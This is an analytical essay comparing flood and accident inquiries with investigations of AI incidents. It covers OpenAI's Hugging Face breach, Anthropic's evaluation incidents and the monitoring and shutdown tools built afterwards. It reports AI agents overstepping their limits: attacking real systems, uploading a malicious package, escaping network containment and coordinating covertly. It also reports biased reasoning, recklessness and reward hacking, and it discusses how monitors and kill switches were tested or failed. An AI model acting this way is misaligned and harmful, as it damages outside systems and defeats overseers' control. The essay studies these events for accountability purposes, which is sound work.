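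OpenAI's standard is now much stricter. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the cost-loss rule, this sets the threshold close to zero. Staff in June would probably have failed that test, but it would be unfair to judge them by a rule that did not yet exist. Investigators can reasonably ask why there was no clear rule. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause or end a test, which suggests that this was uncertain before.

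The alternatives are harder to assess. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal service on 26 June, the day before the alert, but responders did not discover this until 5 July. If staff had stopped the test and examined the service, they might have found it eight days sooner. This might not have prevented the breach, because the agents soon got around OpenAI's July repairs. A pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to fix the wider problem, or at least to tell its leaders about the message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. Calling those researchers on 27 June would have taken very little effort, and they were well placed to recognise that agents should not have been talking to each other.

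Judging by the public evidence, letting the test continue unchanged was probably a poor decision. The case against it would be strong even if the breach had never happened, because the responders had confirmed a serious loss of control and had easy ways to respond. Many harmless precedents could overturn this conclusion. So could the staff's own reasons, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains essentially no employee reasoning.

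OpenAI's claims about its new monitoring need the same scrutiny. OpenAI says its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says that, for its retrospective reviews, it used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this type of behaviour. Designers can build a monitor that catches a past attack once they know what to look for. OpenAI did not publish how often the system raises false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell whether responders will be able to follow the 30-minute rule or will start dismissing alerts out of habit.

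### When "hindsight" becomes an excuse

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and excuse a bad decision because everything looks clearer afterwards. OpenAI's own statements show how wording can affect this judgment. In its technical report, the company conceded that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which means only that one was possible. In a blog post on the same day it wrote "should have", which admits that the company fell short. OpenAI did not explain in either document which signals it meant or what standard it was applying.

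Investigators should still treat the outcome as possible evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence about the original risk or the quality of a decision. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 90% chance that a test carried a 1% risk of disaster, and a 10% chance that the risk was 20%. If a disaster follows, they should raise the probability they give to the higher risk from 10% to about 69%. This ordinary learning becomes hindsight bias only if they also assume that the staff could have known the higher figure.

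The best protection against both mistakes is evidence from before the disaster. In September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about security months before the breach (republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time.

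Investigators should treat those emails like any other alert. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, so investigators should find out how many others these executives received, how specific these two were and how many of the rest came to nothing. But an investigator can judge the executives' answer without knowing about the breach. Missing a release date is a real downside of delay and belongs in the calculation as part of C. The date doesn't affect how likely the agents were to escape or how much damage they could do, so by itself it was never a sufficient reason to carry on.

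## Assigning responsibility to people, organisations and AI systems

Deciding that someone made a poor choice does not settle who should answer for the harm. That depends on four questions, which inquiries often merge:

1. Cause: what produced the harm?
2. Duty: who had an obligation to act?
3. Breach: did they fall short of that obligation?
4. Difference: would acting properly have changed the outcome?

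Whether someone neglected a duty is a separate question from what caused a death, because a flood may kill someone whom nobody had a duty to protect, and an official may neglect a duty without changing who dies. The two questions also need different evidence. A hydrologist can explain why the water rose and a lawyer can say who was required to send the warning, but neither knows whether a particular family would have gone upstairs if their phone had sounded an hour earlier.

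### The Ahr valley

Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated two men for negligent homicide by omission, which means causing deaths by negligently failing to act. They were Jürgen Pföhler, then head of Ahrweiler district, and the volunteer who led its emergency operations team that night. Police interviewed more than 300 witnesses and reviewed 11,000 emergency calls. The state's justice minister set out the prosecutors' reasoning in *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024).

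The prosecutors found that both men had a legal duty to protect people. Pföhler could delegate tasks but not his overall responsibility, and the other man's volunteer status did not excuse him.

The prosecutors also found breaches. The district had no administrative command staff and no adequate plan for running a large operation. It also had no fixed duty roster, so who turned up when the pagers went off was a matter of chance. Most of this was Pföhler's responsibility. On the night he spent only about an hour with the operations team, although he should have stayed throughout. The prosecutors thought some warnings were late or unclear, but did not blame the two men personally, because the team never had an accurate picture of the flood. Rhein-Ahr-Anzeiger (2024) published the prosecutors' instructions to their disaster expert, who had to judge the officials' options by what the officials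 knew at the time.

The prosecutors did not separate whether failing to call for an evacuation earlier was a breach of duty from whether an earlier call would have made a difference. They thought an explicit call to evacuate was urgently needed from about nine in the evening. It came at 23:09 and covered only 50 metres on either side of the river. They still found no breach, because by the time the scale of the flood was clear, a mass evacuation could no longer have worked. That may be right in law, since nobody has to attempt the impossible. But an earlier call would also have alerted local commanders downstream, which would have been useful even if they could not move everyone.

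The case failed because prosecutors could not show that the missing action would have prevented the deaths. Under German law, an omission counts as the cause of a death only if the missing action would have prevented it with a probability bordering on certainty. Reducing the risk is not enough. The expert said that a better command system would have improved people's chances, but he could not say by how much. Firefighters had warned many of those who later died, and some had refused to leave or had gone back for belongings. At a home for disabled people in Sinzig, where twelve residents drowned, the prosecutors thought another half hour might have been enough to save them, which did not meet the legal standard.

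This standard is especially hard to meet when many people die. Suppose, for illustration, that better preparation would have given each of the 135 victims a 20% chance of surviving. It would have saved 27 of them on average, yet prosecutors could not have brought a case over any individual death.

Pföhler's absence raised a similar problem. The prosecutors reasoned that his presence would have changed little, because he had no expertise and would have followed the team's advice. They were probably right about that night, but their reasoning means that the less an official knows about the job, the harder it is to prove that neglecting it changed the outcome.

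The chief public prosecutor's office rejected the families' complaint in October 2025. Its *FAQ* (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz) explains that German law forbids a charge when prosecutors think an acquittal is more likely than a conviction. Ralph and Inka Orth, whose daughter Johanna died at 22, then asked a higher court in Koblenz to order a prosecution. The court refused in June 2026, according to Express' *Eltern von Opfer (22) kämpfen vergeblich*. In October they complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, accusing investigators of not pursuing important leads, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Eltern von Ahrtal-Flutopfer legen Verfassungsbeschwerde ein* (2026) reports.

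Pföhler may still face consequences. In early December the state ministry responsible for local government filed a disciplinary case against him, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ministerium reicht Disziplinarklage gegen Ex-Landrat ein* (2026). Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ministerium möchte Ex-Landrat die Pension aberkennen lassen* reports that the ministry wants a court to withdraw his pension. The ministry must show that he breached his official duties, but it doesn't have to show that a particular person would have lived if he had fulfilled them.

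### Valencia

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the Valencia flood, has been more willing to link inaction to deaths. In October 2026 she found "clear signs" that deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of the city, were avoidable. *La jueza de la dana apunta a Pradas y Argüeso* (El Salto, 2026) reports her view that Salomé Pradas, then the regional interior minister, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented them by doing their jobs. *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that she thought an alert telling people to move to upper floors could have saved lives.

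In November she added that precise alerts had been missing and that telling people to stay inside was wrong for those on ground floors or in garages, according to *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026). This affects whether a better warning would have changed the outcome, as well as whether anyone breached a duty. The mobile alert told people to avoid travelling, and someone in a ground-floor flat could have obeyed it and still drowned.

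Showing that a warning would have saved lives is easier when people only had to climb the stairs. But a message in the Ahr valley at 19:35 also told people to avoid ground-floor flats, and many died anyway. The comparison with Valencia is not exact, because the Ahr message went out through a warning app, while Valencia's alert could reach any working phone nearby. The Ahr case still suggests that a court will want evidence about where each victim was and what they could still have done.

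In November the judge refused to investigate the mayors of the flooded towns. That decision depended on what their duties were, so it is little guide to whether they acted well. Carlos Mazón, the former regional president, still sits in the regional parliament, so only a higher court can investigate him. Marco describes him as a kind of potential suspect who has joined the case as a party. Pradas and Argüeso remain under investigation, and nobody has yet stood trial. Clear signs are enough to continue an investigation, but a conviction would need much stronger proof.

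### La Faute-sur-Mer

Early on 28 February 2010, Storm Xynthia drove the sea over the dykes at La Faute-sur-Mer, on France's Atlantic coast. Twenty-nine people died there, many of them in single-storey houses on low ground. In December 2014 a court sentenced the former mayor, René Marratier, to four years in prison. It found that he had known about the danger for years, failed to inform residents and allowed building on land that could flood. In April 2016 an appeal court also found him guilty, but it reduced the sentence to a suspended two-year term and barred him from public office.

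French law made Marratier's conviction easier. Someone who did not directly cause a death can be guilty if they helped create the dangerous situation, or failed to prevent it, through a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they must have known about. Marratier also had years to tell people about the risk. Ahrweiler's poor preparation was years old too, but it affected residents only through what officials did on one night, so its effect was much harder to trace.

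| | Ahr valley | Valencia | La Faute-sur-Mer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fast flood; some people stayed or returned despite warnings | A flood that trapped people on ground floors and in garages | The sea flooded low-lying houses behind a dyke |
| Duty | The district head and the leader of the operations team | Pradas and Argüeso, in the judge's provisional view, but not the mayors | The mayor |
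| Breach | Poor preparation; the district head's absence | Signs of negligence | Failure to inform residents or control building |
| Difference | Prosecutors could not prove it to near certainty | Signs that some deaths were avoidable | Enough for a conviction |
| Position in December 2026 | No charges; constitutional complaint and disciplinary case pending | Investigation continuing | Suspended sentence; criminal case over |

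### The argument for leaving blame out

Prosecutors spent more than four years on the Ahr case, and the two suspects had good reason to be guarded in what they said. Many safety specialists therefore prefer a no-blame investigation, which aims only to prevent a recurrence and leaves liability and punishment to others. They argue that people disclose more when nobody punishes them for it, and that disclosure prevents more harm than punishment does.

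Danish air traffic control offers good evidence that people disclose more of their errors when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 Denmark made controllers' reports of their own errors confidential and largely exempt from punishment, while keeping penalties for those who failed to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Some of the extra reports were probably trivial, but controllers had clearly been leaving many errors unreported.

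It is harder to test whether disclosure does more good than punishment. Suppose that staff at AI companies see 100 near misses a year. An unreported near miss has a 5% chance of leading to a serious incident, and a reported one has a 1% chance, because someone fixes the problem. If fear of punishment keeps the reporting rate at 20%, there will be about 4.2 serious incidents a year. If protecting staff who report raises the rate to 60%, but also makes people more careless and increases near misses to 110, there will be about 2.9. Near misses would have to rise above about 160 before the protection led to more serious incidents than it prevented.

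Those numbers are invented, but they show that protection works only if companies fix what their staff report, and if the threat of punishment had been preventing little carelessness. No one seems to have measured either at AI companies.

Aviation may also make the argument for protecting people from blame look stronger than it is. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of blame, because a crash could kill them, but an executive who approves a risky test faces no such danger. Protection from blame therefore makes more sense for an engineer who reports a problem than for the company or the executives who set its deadlines.

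### What the families lose

Bereaved families may object that they have to give up justice so that strangers will be safer. After the Koblenz prosecutors dropped their case, Detlef Placzek, the state's commissioner for victims, acknowledged that the law could not satisfy the wish for justice, according to LSJV's *Keine Anklage gegen Ex-Landrat Pföhler*. The Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz accepted that relatives could find the lack of a public trial unsatisfying and distressing, but pointed out that parliament had already examined the disaster in public. A parliamentary committee, however, can't impose a sentence or order anyone to pay compensation.

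The families have a particularly good case when someone knew about a danger and hid it. If investigators had described Marratier's silence only as a weakness in risk communication, they would have given other mayors little idea how seriously to take their duty to inform residents.

The usual compromise is to run criminal and safety investigations in parallel and limit what they share. Police and safety investigators can both use the physical evidence and recordings, but the safety investigators do not hand over what witnesses tell them. After a vintage jet crashed at England's Shoreham air show in 2015, killing eleven people, police asked the air accident investigators for their material. The High Court released the cockpit film to the police but withheld the pilot's statements to investigators. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2019.

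Investigators of AI incidents could divide the evidence in a similar way. Prosecutors would get the transcripts, alerts and messages that staff wrote at the time, because these existed before anyone promised protection, but they would not get interviews given to the safety investigators. Staff could then tell the investigators why they let a test continue, without giving prosecutors a confession, and prosecutors could still build a case from the records.

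Public testimony given under immunity can endanger a later prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, limited immunity so that he would testify about secret arms sales to Iran. A court later set aside his convictions because the televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Congress could create the same problem by questioning AI executives in public under similar protection.

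Private investigators such as METR have a different problem. A company can give METR access by contract, but only legislation can assure employees that METR's notes of their interviews are protected from subpoena.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic changed its view of what caused its own incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic thought the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of the exercise.

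In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis, admitting it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It kept the misconfiguration as a cause but added two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

Some of the evidence came from rerunning the models. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, editing what it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real did little to change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the signs were unmistakable. Other copies of the same model, shown individual results without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a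 real system. The false instructions alone therefore don't explain what the model did.

In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because an internal research model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, which Anthropic took as a sign of better judgement. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed down only about 5% of the time, so the original outcome had been lucky.

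Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But the choice of model also made a large difference. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures need caution because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake.

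Flood investigators almost never get numbers like these when they ask what difference something made. Even with such numbers, AI investigators cannot divide the blame into percentages. If the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it, calling the incident 60% misconfiguration would be meaningless.

Responsibility also extends beyond the model and the network. The table compares Anthropic's incidents with the Hugging Face breach.

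| Layer | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it | Biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Training | OpenAI trained the main model to be highly persistent, with the message board within its reach | Anthropic found no single root cause |
| Test set-up | Many probably impossible tasks; no hacking filters; a way out of the closed environment | An open internet connection; no hacking filters; no stated limits on targets |
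| Staff overseeing the test | Advised on 27 June that it could continue | Did not notice the open connection until a review in July |
| Management | Apparently no clear rule about who could stop a test | Introduced stricter requirements for test partners only afterwards |

Training's share of responsibility is the hardest to judge. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on. It suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in a task, explains much of the difference between models in how often they try to escape a test environment. To test this, it used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the standard models did. The result shows that training a model to reward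 hack can lead it to attack, but not that such training caused either company's incidents.

Investigators may blame the people on duty too readily because they are easier to identify than the people who designed the system they worked in. In Ahrweiler, prosecutors traced the lack of a command staff to the district head instead of blaming the volunteer who had to manage without one. OpenAI's on-call staff deserve the same treatment. If nobody had told them when to stop a test or whom to call, their poor decision on 27 June was partly a management failure.

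Anthropic's July account does not say which company was supposed to check the internet connection. Anthropic says it approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". That's a good attitude for engineers repairing a system, but if each company thought the other was checking, someone still has to assign the job before the next test.

METR may be able to find out more. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI, because investigators can ask what people did as well as what the models did.

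### "The model did it"

The size of a storm helps to explain the deaths, but not why officials were unprepared. After a flood, officials often say that the storm was unprecedented. The 2021 flood in the Ahr valley was extreme. The Koblenz prosecutors noted that no forecast had predicted such a flood, and The Local called it "unforeseeable" in its headline, *German prosecutors drop investigation into unforeseeable flood disaster* (2024). But floods in 1804 and 1910 had also killed dozens of people in the valley, and the district lacked a command staff before any rain fell.

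Saying "the model did it" after an AI incident can serve the same purpose. It may be correct about the cause, but it can also be mistaken for an answer about who had a duty and whether they breached it. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach explains well why the agents attacked, but leaves it largely unclear who could have stopped them.

An AI company has less excuse than a flood authority for failing to foresee an incident. Officials in Ahrweiler did not cause the rain, whereas OpenAI trained the model, gave it the tasks and removed the filters. The model's exact behaviour may have surprised OpenAI, but a company that tests how well a model can break into systems should expect it to try.

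A developer may also have reason to prefer the opposite explanation, because a misconfigured network is embarrassing but easy to repair, while a misaligned model casts doubt on a product customers already use. Anthropic's July diagnosis was the more convenient one for the company, which may still have reached it honestly under pressure to publish quickly. Its test partner would have had the opposite incentive. An investigator should therefore be suspicious of any single-cause account and ask who benefits from it.

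An AI model cannot be held responsible for the harm in the way a person or company can, because it has no legal duties and no money to compensate a victim. Retraining it is more like repairing a dam than punishing an engineer. Investigators should still describe the model's behaviour plainly, because the same model may be running elsewhere, and fixing one network would not fix the other copies.

### Safe harbours for reporting

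A safe harbour applies the no-blame argument to a company's decision about whether to report an incident. American aviation adopted one after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding over their approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

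The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports and began removing the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

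AI regulators could copy most of this. A body with no power to punish would receive the reports. Companies would be protected from fines for the near miss itself only if they reported it promptly and honestly, and they could still have to compensate victims or face penalties for hiding evidence. The protection should also end if a company reports a problem but does nothing about it, because otherwise it could keep filing reports and carry on testing without being fined.

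The main objection to a safe harbour is that companies might gain protection by filing a vague report, which is another reason for officials to check a random sample. Some companies also report without a promise of protection, as Anthropic did when it published its first three incidents within a week of finding them. But other organisations held evidence of those incidents, so staying silent would have been risky for Anthropic. A safe harbour would help most with near misses that only one company knows about.

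The promise of protection should also cover corrections. Anthropic acknowledged after two months that its first explanation was wrong in an important respect. If a company could lose its protection by correcting its account, its lawyers would advise it to defend the first version.

Under these terms, OpenAI could have reported the alert of 27 June without risking a fine for it. Hugging Face could still have claimed compensation for the July attack, and prosecutors could have investigated. The promise could have changed OpenAI's decision in June only if failing to report also carried a penalty, as it does for Danish air traffic controllers.

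## Whether recommendations are carried out

Inquiries assign responsibility for one disaster and make recommendations to prevent the next. A recommendation changes nothing until somebody acts on it, which usually takes five steps:

1. Acceptance: the organisation agrees to act, or refuses and explains why.
2. Owner: a named person or team takes on the work.
3. Money: someone pays for the change and for keeping it running.
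4. Deadline: the owner commits to a date.
5. Check: someone other than the owner finds out whether the change works.

If each step succeeded nine times in ten, only about 59% of recommendations would get through all five. Organisations often announce progress after the first step or two, so readers need to know which of three claims they are making. "Accepted" means the organisation has promised to carry out the recommendation. "Done on paper" means a rule, plan or piece of equipment exists. "Works when tested" means it worked in a drill or a real emergency.

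### Two British reforms

The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 307 people in England. The sea broke through in Lincolnshire on the evening of 31 January and reached Canvey Island in Essex after midnight, but nobody had the job of warning towns further down the coast. A government committee under Lord Waverley recommended a warning system in its interim report that July, and a storm tide warning service was running before the next winter.

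The committee's final report, in May 1954, also recommended a flood barrier across the Thames, but the barrier did not come into use until 1982. The forecasting service unsurprisingly came first, since it needed a few staff and some telephones, while the barrier was far more expensive and would obstruct shipping.

The hardest test of the warnings came on 5 December 2013, when the sea rose higher than in 1953 at several places on the east coast. It flooded about 2,800 properties in England, but nobody is known to have drowned. Better sea walls were part of the reason, but forecasters also saw the surge coming days ahead, and many people left in time.

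Sir Michael Pitt's review of the 2007 floods was similarly successful. At the time, the Environment Agency forecast river levels and the Met Office forecast rain. Pitt wanted them to work through a joint centre. The government said in December 2008 that it supported all 92 of his recommendations, and the Flood Forecasting Centre opened in April 2009, ten months after his final report. Pitt had also asked for an action plan, a senior official to oversee it and regular updates. The government published progress reports in 2009 and a final one in January 2012. In March 2011 it tested the new arrangements in Watermark, a national exercise involving about 10,000 people.

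Pitt also recommended ending the automatic right of new housing estates to connect their surface drains to the public sewers, which overflow in heavy rain. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2010. Wales brought it into force in 2019, but England still had not done so by mid-2025, more than a decade after the government stopped publishing progress reports. Anyone who checked only whether Parliament had legislated would have counted the recommendation as carried out.

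### Why the same advice returns

Researchers for Australia's Bushfire and Natural Hazards Cooperative Research Centre collected 1,336 recommendations from 55 inquiries into disasters and emergencies since 2009. They sorted the recommendations into themes and found that the same themes kept recurring, including emergency plans, training, public warnings and cooperation between agencies.

The study counted what inquiries recommended, not what agencies did afterwards, so it can't show whether governments ignored the earlier inquiries, though some probably did. A recommendation might recur because a state improved its warnings and then had a worse fire, or because one state never read another's report. Some recommendations, such as "improve communication", are also so vague that an inquiry could make them after any disaster, and nobody can say when agencies have finished carrying them out.

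Britain has better evidence of poor follow-up. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990. In September 2024 a House of Lords committee on statutory inquiries complained that governments accept recommendations and then fail to carry them out. It proposed a permanent committee of both Houses to check whether governments act on them.

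The government replied early in 2025 that Parliament should decide about its own committees. But that February, in its response to the inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, it promised a public record of recommendations made by inquiries since 2024. The inquiry had gone further and asked for a legal duty to publish what the government had done about each recommendation, with reasons for any refusal. A public record makes neglect easier to spot, but officials write the entries, so someone else has to check them.

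### Texas passed its laws first

After the flood of July 2025, the Texas legislature passed laws before it investigated the flood. It heard from more than 140 witnesses that summer, and on 5 September the governor signed two laws on camp safety and one on flood sirens. The House and Senate had created their investigating committees only one or two days earlier.

Those committees had a broad task. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that political leaders wanted them to get "to the bottom of" the flooding. The House resolution covered flood preparedness and coordination between local, state and federal government.

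The resulting 115-page report, the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), is much narrower. It reconstructs about three hours at one camp well, drawing on more than 150 interviews. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. The camp's director began an evacuation at about 3 a.m., when every child still had time to walk to higher ground. Instead, he and two other men started moving the children by vehicle, one group of cabins at a time, and nobody used the loudspeakers. At least 39 adults besides the cabin counsellors were on site, but the camp had given them no part in an evacuation.

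The report covers public warnings in much less detail. According to its summary, Kerr County officials effectively disregarded the state's alerts before the storm. The county's top elected official was away, its emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, and nobody was standing in for them. None of the report's twenty numbered conclusions deals with this, because they concern the camp and the confusion that families faced afterwards. Twenty-eight people died at Camp Mystic, while 119 were dead or missing across the county, so the conclusions don't explain why warnings didn't protect the other 91.

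The committees made this choice because the 2025 hearings had covered the county's response but not what happened at the camp. Even so, thousands of pages of testimony are a poor substitute for a finding, because no official has to respond to them.

Lawmakers said the laws they had already passed dealt with every deficiency in the Camp Mystic report except one, that counsellors could not reach the camp's owners during the flood (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report*). "We do not recall being aware of this deficiency," they wrote in a letter attached to the report. Texas Senate minutes show that Senator Charles Perry put a joint letter with Representative Drew Darby on the record that day, and it was probably the same letter. Perry and Darby wrote the two camp safety laws and sat on the investigating committees, so they were partly assessing their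 own legislation.

The new laws left a serious gap. They require a weather radio and a loudspeaker system, which carry warnings to the cabins, but at about 2:30 that morning the most useful information was in the cabins and had to reach the director. Teenage counsellors from the two cabins nearest the river ran through the storm to report that water was coming in. The director and his son decided that the water was running off a hill, and told them to put down towels. Cabin counsellors had no walkie-talkies, and the camp banned phones in cabins. Lawmakers could have addressed this in the same laws if the hearings in the summer of 2025 had examined what happened at the camp. They now plan to address it in the session that begins in January 2027.

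Legislating early also made it hard to know which equipment mattered. Camp Mystic already had loudspeakers and broadband on the night of the flood, but nobody used them to order people out. One of the new laws nevertheless requires every camp to have a fibre-optic connection as well as a second broadband link. Camp operators sued, arguing that fibre was unavailable or too expensive in much of rural Texas. The rule is still law, but in May 2026 the state health department agreed not to enforce it that season for camps that had another backup connection.

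Texas's old rules required camps to have a written evacuation plan for each occupied building, but Camp Mystic passed its inspections without one that complied. A state official agreed that the 2025 inspection had amounted to a "check-off" by what a senator called "basically the food safety person". The new laws improve on this by requiring the department to review each camp's plan every year. Timing an actual evacuation would be better, since a plan that looks fine on paper can fail at night.

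Work under the siren law has moved quickly. Kerr County, which had gone without sirens despite its earlier floods, was among the first to install them and began testing in May 2026. But someone has to be awake to sound the sirens unless the river gauges set them off automatically. According to the committees' report, Texas sets no minimum qualifications for a county's emergency coordinator and can't make local officials attend the state's briefings before a storm. A conclusion about the county would have drawn attention to both gaps.

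Lawmakers were still right to act in 2025, because the next regular session was more than a year away and waiting for the report would have meant another summer under the old rules. They were wrong to judge the later findings mainly against laws they had already passed. They could have treated the first laws as provisional, as Queensland treated its interim flood report, and set a date to revise them. Gainey (2026), in *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures*, reports that the legislature will use the findings to guide later changes, so some of this may still happen.

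### The NTSB can only recommend

Even the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which many people want to copy for AI, can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. US law requires the transport secretary to answer an NTSB recommendation within 90 days, saying whether the department will carry it out and, if not, why. The board then publicly rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable. It has long said that recipients eventually adopt more than 80% of its recommendations.

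Recommendations can take decades to carry out. The NTSB began asking for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding after a crash in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required them only in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and railways finished installing them in December 2020. By the board's count, the systems could have prevented more than 150 accidents over that half-century, which killed more than 300 people.

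A year after the January 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB finished its investigation and made 50 recommendations. Congress considered two bills, and the board objected that the House version, the ALERT Act, was too weak. House leaders then revised it with the board's advice. In March, the NTSB accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the revised bill would require actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations".

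The two chambers still had to agree on one bill, and the agencies then had to do the work. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) complained on 27 July that Congress had left for its summer break without acting on a final bill. She credited Congress with historic steps, but said the country was no closer to addressing many of the serious gaps that had contributed to the collision. The NTSB had received an immediate response to its urgent recommendations in March 2025, when a minister could act alone.

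The board's objections were still useful. Without them, Congress could have passed the weaker bill and announced that it had dealt with the collision. An investigator that keeps operating after publishing its report can say publicly that a remedy falls short. Queensland's commission and Pitt's review could not do this because they closed.

Many countries don't get as far as making a recommendation. Investigators publish final reports on only about half of the air accidents they investigate under international rules, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Final reports are generally due within a year, but China has not published one on the 2022 China Eastern crash. Mark Searle of IATA, the airlines' trade association, called the 50% figure unacceptable and saw no sign of progress.

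Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation said that investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down deliberately. AI investigators are likely to face both problems, since experts are scarce and a report may embarrass a company the government backs. A treaty or law that only requires governments to publish reports will not be enough.

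### What OpenAI has done since the breach

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face breach contains a four-part action plan covering security, monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and incident response. The plan mixes completed changes with promised ones. In passages labelled "Changes made", OpenAI often writes that it "is developing" a tool or that a protocol "will" do something.

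Some work had started earlier. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, was careful to describe this as a pause in some aspects of training. Outsiders could not verify the pause because nobody independent monitors what the company's computers are running.

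An incident tested the plan on 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published it. A research model found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

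The monitoring worked, but the containment failed. A model reaching the internet surely counts as severe, so under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, the job should have stopped much sooner. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so the delay may not have been the staff's fault. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

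The table sets out what has happened to each part of the plan since August.

| Promise in August | What OpenAI has since reported | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict research jobs' access to the internet | Frontier training now runs offline, with several layers of isolation | None reported |
| Run risky code in isolated virtual machines | Now required in research | None reported |
| Use AI models to attack its own defences | Done at large scale; testing continues | None reported |
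| Improve security monitoring of the network | If a model reaches the internet, an alert goes out and the job stops automatically | None reported |
| Build a way to halt jobs quickly | A central system stops output within 35 seconds of a decision | None reported |
| Monitor models' written reasoning | All use of frontier models in research is monitored | METR and Redwood Research staff tested internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities |
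| Train models to behave better | Safety techniques apply at more stages of training | None reported |
| Test alignment throughout development | Tests come before staff use and again before release | Third parties test the most capable models before release |
| Clarify who responds to incidents and who may stop a test | Safety reviews between stages; any employee can propose an incident for disclosure | None reported |

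OpenAI deserves credit for looking hard for weaknesses in its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes using its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Publishing such results is much more useful than announcing that a system is secure. But OpenAI chose the attackers, set the rules and judged the outcome, and the attacking models may share blind spots with the ones it is trying to contain.

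The shutdown tool is the clearest example of a promise that was kept. The August plan said OpenAI was developing it, and in November OpenAI's *Control Room* described the finished system. The tool covers every research job, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program, and it should stop models even if the tool itself breaks down. This matters for very large jobs, such as the one in which OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

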